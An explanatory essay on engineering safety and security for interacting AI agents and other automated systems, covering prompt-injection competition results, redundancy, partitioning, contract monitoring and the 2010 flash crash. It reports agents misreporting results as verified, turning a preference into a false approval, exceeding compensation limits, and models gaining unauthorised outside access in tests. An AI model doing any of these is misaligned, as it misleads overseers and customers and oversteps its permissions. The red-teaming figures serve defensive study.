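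These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the programs attacking the detectors received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores. Most thieves have less computing power and less information, and Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences also depended on a model resisting or recognising an attack. Unlike CaMeL, none fixed the agent's actions in advance.

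An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get agents running 13 different models to do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because the competitors could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

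Newer models resist these particular attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger automated attacker, which tried in 100 scenarios to make a model use a tool for something unrelated to the user's request.

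Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models attacked it with 150 tries per scenario. When Argon itself ran the attack, it resisted in only 87, and in 66 when the attacker had up to 320 tries. The other six models resisted in between 1 and 10 scenarios at 320 tries. These figures probably overstate the danger to Gemini's users, because the researchers had switched off Google's external defences and the unrelated actions were not necessarily harmful. But Argon's score depended on which model attacked it and how many tries the attacker had, so a resistance score means little without a description of the attacker.

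*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of disguised attack to the training raised this only to 96.6%, so the defence had evidently learned something more general than the appearance of particular attacks. However, it also refused about 10% of the requests in a test for excessive caution. Attacks designed specifically to defeat the defence are also harder to stop than attacks from families missing from the training data.

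### Outvoting a faulty copy

A system can survive even an undetected attack if its sound parts outvote the part that an attacker controls. The payment company could keep its record of payments on several computers, which engineers call replication, and accept the answer that most of them give. A copy that stops working is fairly easy to handle, but a copy under an attacker's control may report to one computer that an order is paid and to another that it isn't. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

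In the standard setting, surviving *f* faulty copies takes 3*f* + 1 copies in total, the same number as for the clocks that keep a common time. The reason is easiest to see when messages can take any length of time to arrive:

1. With *n* copies, *f* faulty ones may never answer, so the company has to decide after *n* − *f* replies.
2. The missing replies may come from sound copies that are merely slow. All *f* faulty copies may therefore be among those that replied.
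3. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* true replies, which must outnumber the *f* false ones. So *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

The company needs four copies in total to survive one faulty copy. It can then decide after three replies, at most one of which is false. With only three copies, it would have to decide after two replies, and if they disagreed, it could not tell which was true.

This argument holds no matter why a copy fails, whether from a broken disk, a bribed employee or an attack that nobody has seen before, as long as no more than *f* copies are faulty at once. But if all the computers run the same program, whether there are four or 100, a thief who finds a flaw in it can take over all of them and make them agree on a false record.

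### How often different copies share a flaw

One remedy is to have separate teams write the copies, though these can still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program independently. In a million random tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

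*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and obtained 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake. They needed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line.

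Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes of one very bad program but could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the request.

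Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

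*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even greater overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it.

Comparing models in pairs can hide the most serious problem, that they may all fail at once. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair has one wrong question in common. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another, a different pair fails on each of the first three questions, and all three models get the fourth right. The pairwise figures are identical, but only in the first case do all three models fail on the same question.

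Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted these joint failures for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas an estimate from the pairwise figures gave 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such cases (the 95% interval is 3% to 8%). On these 330 problems, a system that picks one of the models' answers could have been right at most 94.8% of the time.

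Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks, by about 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

Even models with perfectly independent errors would share the same instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of any size judges software against a specification it did not write. If the payment company's specification says to release the money when the van leaves the depot, four programs that follow it correctly will all release the money too early.

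### Recovery and resilience

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers recovery in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, volume 2 of its Special Publication 800-160, which it revised in 2021. The guide tells engineers to assume that a skilled attacker will get in and may stay for a long time without anyone noticing. It sets four goals, which the owners of the delivery network could pursue as follows:

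- **Anticipate.** They decide which deliveries matter most, such as medicines, and practise restoring their records from backups.
- **Withstand.** During an attack they keep the most important deliveries going, if necessary by taking orders over the telephone.
- **Recover.** They reinstall the affected agents and restore the last sound copy of the records.
- **Adapt.** They change the network to suit new conditions and threats, including what the attack has taught them.

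The owners can do most of this without knowing how an attacker will get in, but they must know which functions are essential and which backup is sound. If an attacker alters the payment company's records 30 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every remaining backup will contain the false entries. Recovery therefore depends partly on detecting the change while a sound backup still exists.

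Limiting damage also depends on the original design. The National Academies recommend dividing a system so that an error in one part does not harm the others, and warn that engineers must plan this early. Adding resilience to a finished system may be even harder than adding other kinds of security. In the delivery network, nobody is in charge of the original design, so each owner can plan only for its own part.

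### Learning from the first victim

Software makers adapt by issuing patches. Someone, perhaps a researcher or the victim of an attack, discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the maker. The maker writes, tests and releases a fix, and customers install it. Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing the details, but often set a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore them. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then use it against customers who haven't installed the fix.

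Dziemian and colleagues also restricted access to the attacks from their competition. They gave each AI developer the attacks on its own models and published only 95, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models.

Patching can be slow. The National Academies note that suppliers may update a component only occasionally, and that customers often have to test an update extensively to make sure it works with everything else they use. If no update is available, engineers may have to isolate the component.

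People keep losing money until someone notices the flaw, the maker fixes it and customers install the fix. Suppose 200 shops use the same ordering software, and thieves find a flaw that lets them rob two shops a day, taking $50,000 from each. If it takes 10 days for anyone to notice, five for the maker to produce a fix and five for the shops to install it, the thieves rob 40 shops and take $2 million. If someone notices after one day, the thieves rob 22 shops and take $1.1 million. The remaining shops are protected because the early robberies revealed the flaw.

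This way of learning works if the first losses are bearable and the repair spreads faster than the harm. If the thieves could rob all 200 shops in one night, they would take $10 million before the patch could protect any of them. Software agents act in seconds, so an attack on a widely used agent could reach every shop before anyone had read the first alert. Some harms also cannot be undone. The payment company can refund stolen money, but it cannot make a customer's stolen address private again.

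In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020), Marron, Limonad and colleagues argue that autonomous systems must sometimes handle a new situation correctly the first time it occurs. They propose general rules that do not name a particular danger, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would decide in advance how each machine should apply the rule. A self-driving car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once. Stock exchanges halt trading for a similar reason.

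These rules are proposals, and an experiment would have to show how often they prevent harm. They also require a machine to recognise that it doesn't understand the situation, which is again the problem of detection. Slowing down is not always safe either, because a parcel left in the courier's van overnight may contain medicine that a patient is waiting for.

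## Applying security methods to interactions among autonomous systems

A barrier against attackers can also prevent accidents, which was part of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for least privilege. The computer scientist John Rushby has worked on both computer security and aircraft safety. He notes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that security engineers generally assume a stronger opponent than safety engineers do, because they prepare for malice as well as natural faults.

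But a barrier stops only the actions its rules forbid, and in many accidents every action was permitted. Whether a security method helps therefore depends on how the components came to affect one another.

### How sound components fail together

*Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) divides unanticipated interactions into two classes. In the first, components interact through a pathway that nobody intended. For example, two shops' agents might run on the same rented computer, and one might slow the other by taking all the processor time. In the second, the pathway is intended, but a component uses it in a way that nobody expected. The shops' agents are supposed to send orders to the courier, but nobody expected them to repeat unanswered orders until the channel collapsed.

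Rushby (2013), in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, shows in three lines how such interactions can defeat careful verification. Write *A* ‖ *B* for components *A* and *B* running together, and ⊢ for "delivers":

*A* ‖ *B* ⊢ *P*
*A* ‖ *C* ⊢ *Q*
*A* ‖ *B* ‖ *C* ⊬ *P*

Suppose a payment company's agent handles one transaction at a time, and a bookshop's agent closes every transaction within five seconds. Engineers prove that with these two agents, no bookshop payment waits longer than ten seconds. A grocer's agent keeps each transaction open for up to an hour in case the customer cancels, and engineers prove that the grocer never pays for a cancelled order. When all three agents run together, the grocer's guarantee still holds, but a bookshop payment may have to wait an hour, even though the other two agents work exactly as before. The proof of the ten-second limit was correct,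 but it applied only to a network without the grocer's agent.

Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft and engines, and examines most other components only as parts of them. Car makers have had similar trouble. Integrating separately developed engine and transmission controls could take them six months, mostly because of unplanned side effects.

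Engineers developed MILS, the architecture in Rushby's title, for secure computers. Rushby suggests also using it against accidental interactions, along with monitors and methods of proof. All of these need a specified property to protect, such as *P*, so they don't address requirements that nobody has thought of.

### Closing the pathways nobody intended

Partitioning means separating components so that they can affect each other only through permitted channels. Older aircraft had it almost by accident, because the autopilot and the flight management system, which plans the route, each had their own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating.

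Modern aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which many critical functions share computers and networks. Engineers therefore have to use software and hardware to recreate the separation that functions had when they ran on their own computers. Space partitioning prevents one function from reading or changing another's memory. Time partitioning gives each function a fixed share of the processor. For example, a processor might divide each 100-millisecond cycle into 40 milliseconds for the autopilot, 40 for flight management and 20 for a maintenance log. A maintenance program stuck in an endless loop then wastes only its own 20 milliseconds in each cycle.

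Networks need similar protection because one faulty component that transmits constantly can block messages from the rest. Engineers add devices that limit when or how often each component may transmit. These devices can also fail, so such networks are hard to design, but manufacturers now sell them ready-made.

The main advantage of partitioning is that engineers can add a component without invalidating what they have already proved about the others. Rushby calls this the preservation of prior properties. The payment company could achieve it by running a separate copy of its agent for each shop. The grocer's open transactions would then delay only the grocer, and *P* would still hold no matter how many shops were added, provided the copies did not compete for some other resource.

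Partitioning also reduces the amount of software that engineers have to trust. Rushby describes an encryption device between a private network and a public one. No unencrypted message may reach the public side, but the addresses must stay readable so the public network can deliver the messages. The device therefore needs a bypass that carries addresses around the encryption. If all its programs run together on an ordinary operating system, a flaw in any of them could leak a message.

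In Rushby's partitioned design, data can cross from the private side to the public side only through the encryption program or the bypass. Engineers must verify that the encryption program encrypts everything and that the bypass carries only a small amount of data that looks like addresses. The large network programs on either side can have many flaws without exposing a message. A separation kernel, a minimal program whose main job is to keep partitions apart, lets all these parts share one processor. Rushby described such kernels in a 1981 paper on secure systems. They now also suit aircraft, which is a good sign that the method works against accidents as well as attacks.

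Partitioning alone can guarantee only that information does not flow where it shouldn't. In the encryption device, it ensures that every message passes through the encryption program or the bypass, but not that either of them works correctly. Most safety properties depend on what components do with the information they are supposed to exchange.

### Limiting what travels on intended pathways

A wrapper is a layer of software around a component that restricts what goes in and out. Suppose the courier can handle 200 orders a minute from eight shops. A wrapper around its agent could accept at most 25 orders a minute from each shop. The total could then never exceed 8 × 25 = 200, so the courier would not need to predict whether extra orders would come from a thief, a Christmas rush or agents repeating themselves.

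Wrappers can also disable functions that a system does not need. A courier that buys a ready-made agent might use its ordering function but not its ability to negotiate prices. If a wrapper blocks every message about prices, other agents cannot trigger that ability by accident.

The design of the channel also affects whether trouble spreads. If the courier's agent has to wait for the bookshop to confirm each status message, a stalled bookshop can stall the courier. If the agent instead posts the latest status where the bookshop can read it, trouble at the bookshop cannot reach the courier through that channel. Rushby recommends such one-way control wherever possible.

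A monitor can detect violations that a simple limit would miss. In some aircraft systems, a very simple component monitors the main component and shuts it down if it violates a safety property. Engineers can also monitor whether their assumptions hold. If the payment company relies on shops to close transactions within five seconds, its monitor can treat any shop that takes longer as having failed and cancel the transaction.

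These measures mostly replace one kind of failure with a milder one. The courier's wrapper rejects the 26th order even if it is genuine and another shop has sent none. This is worthwhile in an aircraft, where backup systems usually cope better with a component that stops than with one that misbehaves. In the delivery network, it helps only if the shops can handle a rejection sensibly. If their agents immediately resend the order, the wrapper has to keep rejecting it.

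### Checking that the components' assumptions match

Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to show that components work correctly together. They verify that component *A* guarantees property *p* if its surroundings deliver property *q*, and separately that component *B* guarantees *q* if its surroundings deliver *p*. When *A* and *B* run together, each supplies the property the other depends on, so under certain technical conditions the pair delivers both *p* and *q*.

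This may look circular, but it is valid for suitable promises that something will never happen. Suppose the bookshop's agent never sends more than 100 messages a minute as long as the courier's agent has not done so, and the courier's agent makes the same promise about the bookshop's. At the start, neither has broken its promise. To break it, one of them would have to go first, which both have ruled out. (The engineers must also rule out the possibility that both break it at the same instant.)

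The same reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen, as the deadlock shows. The bookshop's agent promises to close its transaction once somebody has settled who gets the last van space. The grocer's agent promises to settle that once it can open a transaction. Both agents can wait forever without breaking their promises. Engineers therefore also need to show that some agent can always proceed without waiting for another. They can do this by requiring every agent to reserve its van space before opening a transaction.

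*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the valid form of circular reasoning for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent promises only that certain things will never happen, and may rely on all the others to keep their promises. Software blocks any action by an agent that would break that agent's own promises.

In practice, the designers of *A* and *B* may never have heard of each other, so one is unlikely to guarantee exactly what the other assumes. Rushby suggests calculating the weakest assumption under which a component still works. The payment company might find that it only needs the shops to close every transaction within five seconds. It could publish this condition, and each new shop could check its agent against it without studying the other shops' agents. The grocer's agent, which keeps transactions open for an hour,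 would fail the check before it delayed anybody.

### Finding assumptions nobody wrote down

The calculation is useful only if it finds the assumptions that designers make without noticing. Rushby uses a self-checking pair, a common device in safety-critical systems, to demonstrate how software can help. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, the controller and the monitor, which perform the same calculation. A checker compares their results and passes one of them on if they agree. Otherwise, it raises a fault flag and another part of the system takes over.

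The designers know that the pair will fail if both processors break and give the same wrong answer. Rushby asked whether anything else could make the pair deliver a wrong result without raising the flag.

Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a mathematical model for any behaviour that violates a stated claim. The model included an imaginary third processor that always receives the right input and never fails. The claim was that whenever the flag is down, the pair's output matches the imaginary processor's. The distributor and both real processors could fail in any way, but for simplicity the pair's checker could not fail.

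Each time the model checker found a case in which the claim was false, Rushby added an assumption that ruled the case out and ran the search again. After the fourth assumption, the model checker confirmed that the claim held.

The table illustrates the four cases with processors that should square their input. The correct input is 5, so the correct output is 25. In each row, the two outputs agree on a wrong answer, so the checker accepts it.

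| What goes wrong | Controller | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Both processors are faulty | Receives 5, gives 24 | Receives 5, gives 24 |
| The distributor sends two different wrong inputs, and both processors work | Receives 3, gives 9 | Receives −3, gives 9 |
| The distributor sends one wrong input, and the processor with the right input is faulty | Receives 3, gives 9 | Receives 5, gives 9 |
| The distributor sends the same wrong input to both, and both processors work | Receives 3, gives 9 | Receives 3, gives 9 |

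The case of 3 and −3 is the most instructive. Both processors work correctly, and their agreement, which is supposed to prove that the answer is right, hides the fault in the distributor. Even a distributor as simple as a soldered joint between wires can send two different values, because a poor joint can weaken the voltage so that one processor reads a 1 and the other reads a 0.

A less abstract model would probably have missed this case. Engineers often replace the real calculation with a trivial one, such as adding 1, which hides the problem because different inputs always give different outputs. Rushby's model left the calculation unspecified, so the model checker could cover calculations that give the same output for different inputs.

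A small design change removes the problem. Each processor sends the checker its input as well as its output. The checker compares 3 with −3, finds that they differ and raises the flag. The designers no longer have to assume that this case won't happen.

The other three cases remain. Two of them require two faults at once, which engineers may judge too improbable to worry about. In the third, the distributor sends 3 to both processors. The change does not help there because the inputs match, so anyone who uses a self-checking pair has to handle that case another way.

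The model checker needed a precise statement of the correct result but no list of failure scenarios, and it could search only what was in the model. The method is therefore good at finding unknown ways that modeled components can cause a known harm.

### The same methods for AI agents

On 1 May 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). Much of the advice applies Rushby's methods to agents built on language models.

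ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and its partners recommend several forms of partitioning. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent or key not listed there. Agents should use only approved tools, and organisations should isolate high-risk agents from the rest. These measures give one agent fewer ways to affect another.

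The agencies recommend strict controls on the remaining pathways wherever one agent hands work to another. A central service should check the agent's identity and permissions at every request rather than rely on an earlier approval. An organisation can send all messages between its agents through a gateway, a program that forwards only the messages the rules allow. The gateway works like the courier's wrapper. The agencies also recommend interrupting tasks that run too long and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

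The agencies also consider dangers other than attacks. In one of their scenarios, a small flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague tasks until the traffic strains the system. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. An attacker's tool appears only after that. Because many risks arise between components rather than inside them, the agencies recommend STPA-Sec, the method that starts from losses and examines the commands that could lead to them.

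Assume-guarantee reasoning is harder to apply, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. One solution is to enforce the guarantee from outside. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a separate service supplies valid refund limits, and it requires the agent to stay within them. Software monitors the agent's tool calls and checks them against the contract. If the limit is $50 and the agent tries to refund $80, the agent is at fault. If the service wrongly reports the limit as $100, the same refund points to a failed assumption instead. The company can then see which component to repair.

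*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) presents a way to prove guarantees for groups of agents and reuse the proofs in larger systems. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can trace which contracts relied on the old policy. This saves work, but they still have to check whether each new combination is compatible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from the properties of their individual agents.

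### Do these methods prevent accidents?

Experience with aircraft is somewhat encouraging. Rushby notes that the amount of safety-critical software in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, but the accident rate does not. Partitioning is probably part of the reason, but so are testing, certification and well-trained crews, and these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, who simulated company workflows to look for failures that arise between agents. In one workflow, five service agents dealt with the same customer. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation on its own authority, but the company's limit was $40 per customer per quarter. Payments that were each permitted together exceeded this limit in 47 of 60 runs, and this happened with all ten language models tested.

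Ma and colleagues found that in about 69% of all runs in which the total went over $40, the agent whose payment crossed the limit could already see the earlier total. Only one agent in 48 such runs mentioned the limit. More information alone would therefore not have been a reliable solution.

Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that every payment went through one check, which added up what all the agents had paid the customer. The limit held in all 20 new runs. These runs used only one model, which had exceeded the limit in two of its six earlier runs, so the improvement was smaller than it appears from the overall figures. But the result does not depend much on the model, because the check blocks any payment over the limit, whatever the agents decide.

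In another workflow, an assistant passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. The assistant's message did not specify what the employee was allowed to know, and the specialist did not request that information. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. Ma and colleagues changed the system so that every request had to include the employee's identity and a list of permitted information, and software rejected any request without them. No restricted information reached the employee in 20 new runs.

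That is promising, though 20 clean runs would still be consistent with a true leak rate as high as 16%. The protection was also weaker than the payment check because software ensured only that the specialist received the list. The specialist could still read the whole record, so the protection depended on it following an instruction to reveal only what the list allowed.

Accurate reporting was harder to enforce in a third workflow, in which a finance manager personally favoured a discount that the pricing committee had not approved. As agents summarised and forwarded the discussion, they sometimes turned the manager's preference into an approval, and 38 of 150 runs ended with an email that misinformed the customer about the discount's status. After Ma and colleagues strengthened the check before sending, 3 of 20 emails were still wrong. A program can reliably add up payments, but it needs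 something closer to understanding to judge whether a summary has changed the meaning of a conversation.

A successful repair can also leave a related failure possible. In some of the runs with the payment check, the finance department rejected a request for compensation and another agent then paid it on its own authority. The check allowed the payment because the total stayed below $40. In a contract-review workflow, the repaired system never approved a defective contract in 20 runs, but all 20 contracts were defective, so a system that rejected everything would have had the same result.

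These experiments dealt with existing written rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of failures, using records of 95 runs in which teams of AI agents had failed at tasks such as answering research questions. For each run, a language model identified where the error began and which kinds of control could have detected and reached it.

Separating information flows could have addressed the error in only 4% of the runs, compared with 32% for enforcing rules while the agents worked and 74% for having an independent judge examine the evidence. In 72% of the runs, the records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

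These percentages are a language model's judgements, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the controls in place. The agents also had little opportunity to damage anything outside their own work, so barriers had little to protect. Still, the low figures for separation and rules make sense, because a false statement in a permitted message uses an intended pathway and breaks no access rule. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) points out that agents can then make the error worse by repeating it to one another, even without an attacker.

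The Five Eyes agencies present no measurements of how often their recommended controls prevent accidents. They warn that existing tests of AI agents only partly reflect real conditions, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

### Where partitions fail

Software partitions can control the messages between components, but they cannot block a pathway through the physical world. Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which exchanged no messages. In July 2000, a tyre burst as a Concorde took off from Paris, and debris struck the wing and ruptured a tank. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed.

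The delivery network has physical pathways too. Two couriers with separate computers, maps and payment companies could still block each other's vans in a narrow street. The deadlock also depends on something physical, the last space in the van. The courier could partition the van by reserving five of its ten spaces for each shop. But if the bookshop had eight parcels and the grocer two, three of the bookshop's parcels would stay behind while three spaces remained empty. Owners often connect systems to share resources, so they can't partition everything.

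Partitions also depend on correct configuration. The data specifying which functions on an aircraft's shared computers may communicate takes up many megabytes, and one wrong entry can open a pathway even if the separation kernel works perfectly. Misconfiguration has also caused problems in AI safety tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, although it also found fault with the models' behaviour. Each incident involved a single copy of a model working alone, so the incidents are evidence about barriers rather than interactions between agents.

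Before starting their agents, owners can test a barrier by trying to send something across it. They have to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes, which in the delivery network could be every time a shop joins or an agent gets a new tool. They will test only the pathways they know about. For example, an engineer who confirms that two agents cannot exchange messages may not think to check whether both can edit the same customer's address.

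## Harmful interactions with no attacker and no broken rule

The agents in the delivery network can stay inside every partition, obey every rule and still do harm together. They did this when they stopped serving certain streets, which broke no rule because none required anyone to serve every street.

### Requirements that nobody thought of

Rushby calls such a missing rule an unanticipated requirement. Engineers verify all the components, combine them and prove that the whole system has properties *P*, *Q* and *R*. The system then fails because it also needed a property *S*, which none of the engineers had thought of. If they had tried to prove *S*, they would have discovered the problem.

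People often overlook *S* because it cannot be expressed in terms of the individual components. One of Rushby's examples is the synchronisation of Internet routers, which regularly send updates to their neighbours. The routers start at different moments, but if each one resets its timer after dealing with its neighbours' updates, the timers can gradually synchronise until all the routers send updates at once and slow the network down. A router's specification can say "send an update every 30 seconds", but it is unlikely to say "do not all send at once", because that rule makes no sense for a single router.

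A monitor compares what happens with a rule, so it cannot enforce *S* until somebody has written *S* down. Even then, the rule may not specify which agent to stop. Suppose the owners agree that at least one agent must serve each street. If all the agents decline a trip to the same street, the network has broken the rule, but no agent has broken it more than any other, so the owners still have to decide which one should take the trip.

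Rushby describes a proposal by Black and Koopman for breaking a requirement of this kind into parts. A self-driving car must not collide with anything, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the engine. Black and Koopman suggest giving each component a goal of its own, so that

no collision = braking goal + steering goal + acceleration goal + *X*,

where *X* stands for whatever the separate goals leave out. Designers then try to make *X* as small as possible. Rushby thinks this takes too simple a view of how goals combine when components interact. It also works only for an overall goal that somebody has already stated.

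### Limits that cannot be divided

Even when the owners know exactly what must not happen, they may be unable to turn that knowledge into a sensible rule for each agent. Suppose 50 agents trade the same share. Each is allowed to sell up to 2 units a minute, and the market can absorb 40 units a minute without a sharp fall in price. Each agent sells its 2 units in about one minute out of five.

If the agents decide independently, they sell 50 × 0.2 × 2 = 20 units a minute on average, and they exceed 40 in only about one minute in 3,100. But suppose they all react to the same signal, which triggers a sale in one minute out of five. They still average 20 units a minute, but they sell 100 units in each of those minutes and nothing in the others. No agent has exceeded its limit. Each agent's trading record could look the same in both cases, so an inspector who checked the agents one at a time would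 find no difference.

The highest equal cap that is safe in every case is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 units per agent. This cuts each agent's limit by 60%. If the agents are independent and each still sells in one minute out of five, their average combined sales fall to 8 units, a fifth of what the market could absorb.

A shared counter that accepts only the first 40 units each minute would do much better. It would refuse 60 of the 100 units if all the agents sold at once, and would hardly ever interfere when they acted independently. Ma and colleagues added a similar check to their compensation workflow, and it worked because every payment passed through it.

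The loss from separate caps grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose two traders share a limit of 40 units, and either could use all of it. If they sell *x* and *y* units, the safe combinations are those with *x* + *y* ≤ 40, which form a triangle with an area of 800 on a graph. Separate caps of 20 allow only a square with an area of 400, or half of the safe combinations, and no other safe pair of fixed caps allows more. With *n* traders, equal caps allow *n*!/*n*ⁿ of the safe combinations, which is 22% for three traders and less than 0.04% for ten.

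Owners can enforce some rules on a group of agents by applying them to each agent separately. If no agent can read customers' card numbers, the group cannot read them either, unless someone else supplies them. Least privilege and partitioning depend mostly on rules like this. Limits on totals or timing are harder to enforce this way, because whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others are doing.

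### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved a combination of this kind. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their joint findings in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

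The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. The official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, calls this a "hot potato" effect. In 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

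This is dangerous when a seller trades in proportion to volume. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the fund's program sells 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy. Each program treats the other's activity as a sign of a busy market.

By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

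Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that the way high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices did not change during the crash. A detector that watched for a change in this pattern would therefore not have flagged them. The sale they faced, however, was unusually large. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

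In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the market. He had used a program to place large sell orders and move or cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. Sarao later admitted to spoofing in a settlement. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. The court order found that they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

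In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed orders and completed trades to the nearest millisecond. Sarao's orders were several steps away from the current price, and imbalances that far away had little or no relationship to later price changes. Aldrich and colleagues find the data consistent with the official explanation, a huge sale in an unsettled market. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody could have foreseen that result.

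They also found a delay in trade reports that neither explanation covers. Around the start of the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 began to arrive later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered soon afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delay had frightened traders out of the market or was only a symptom of the rush.

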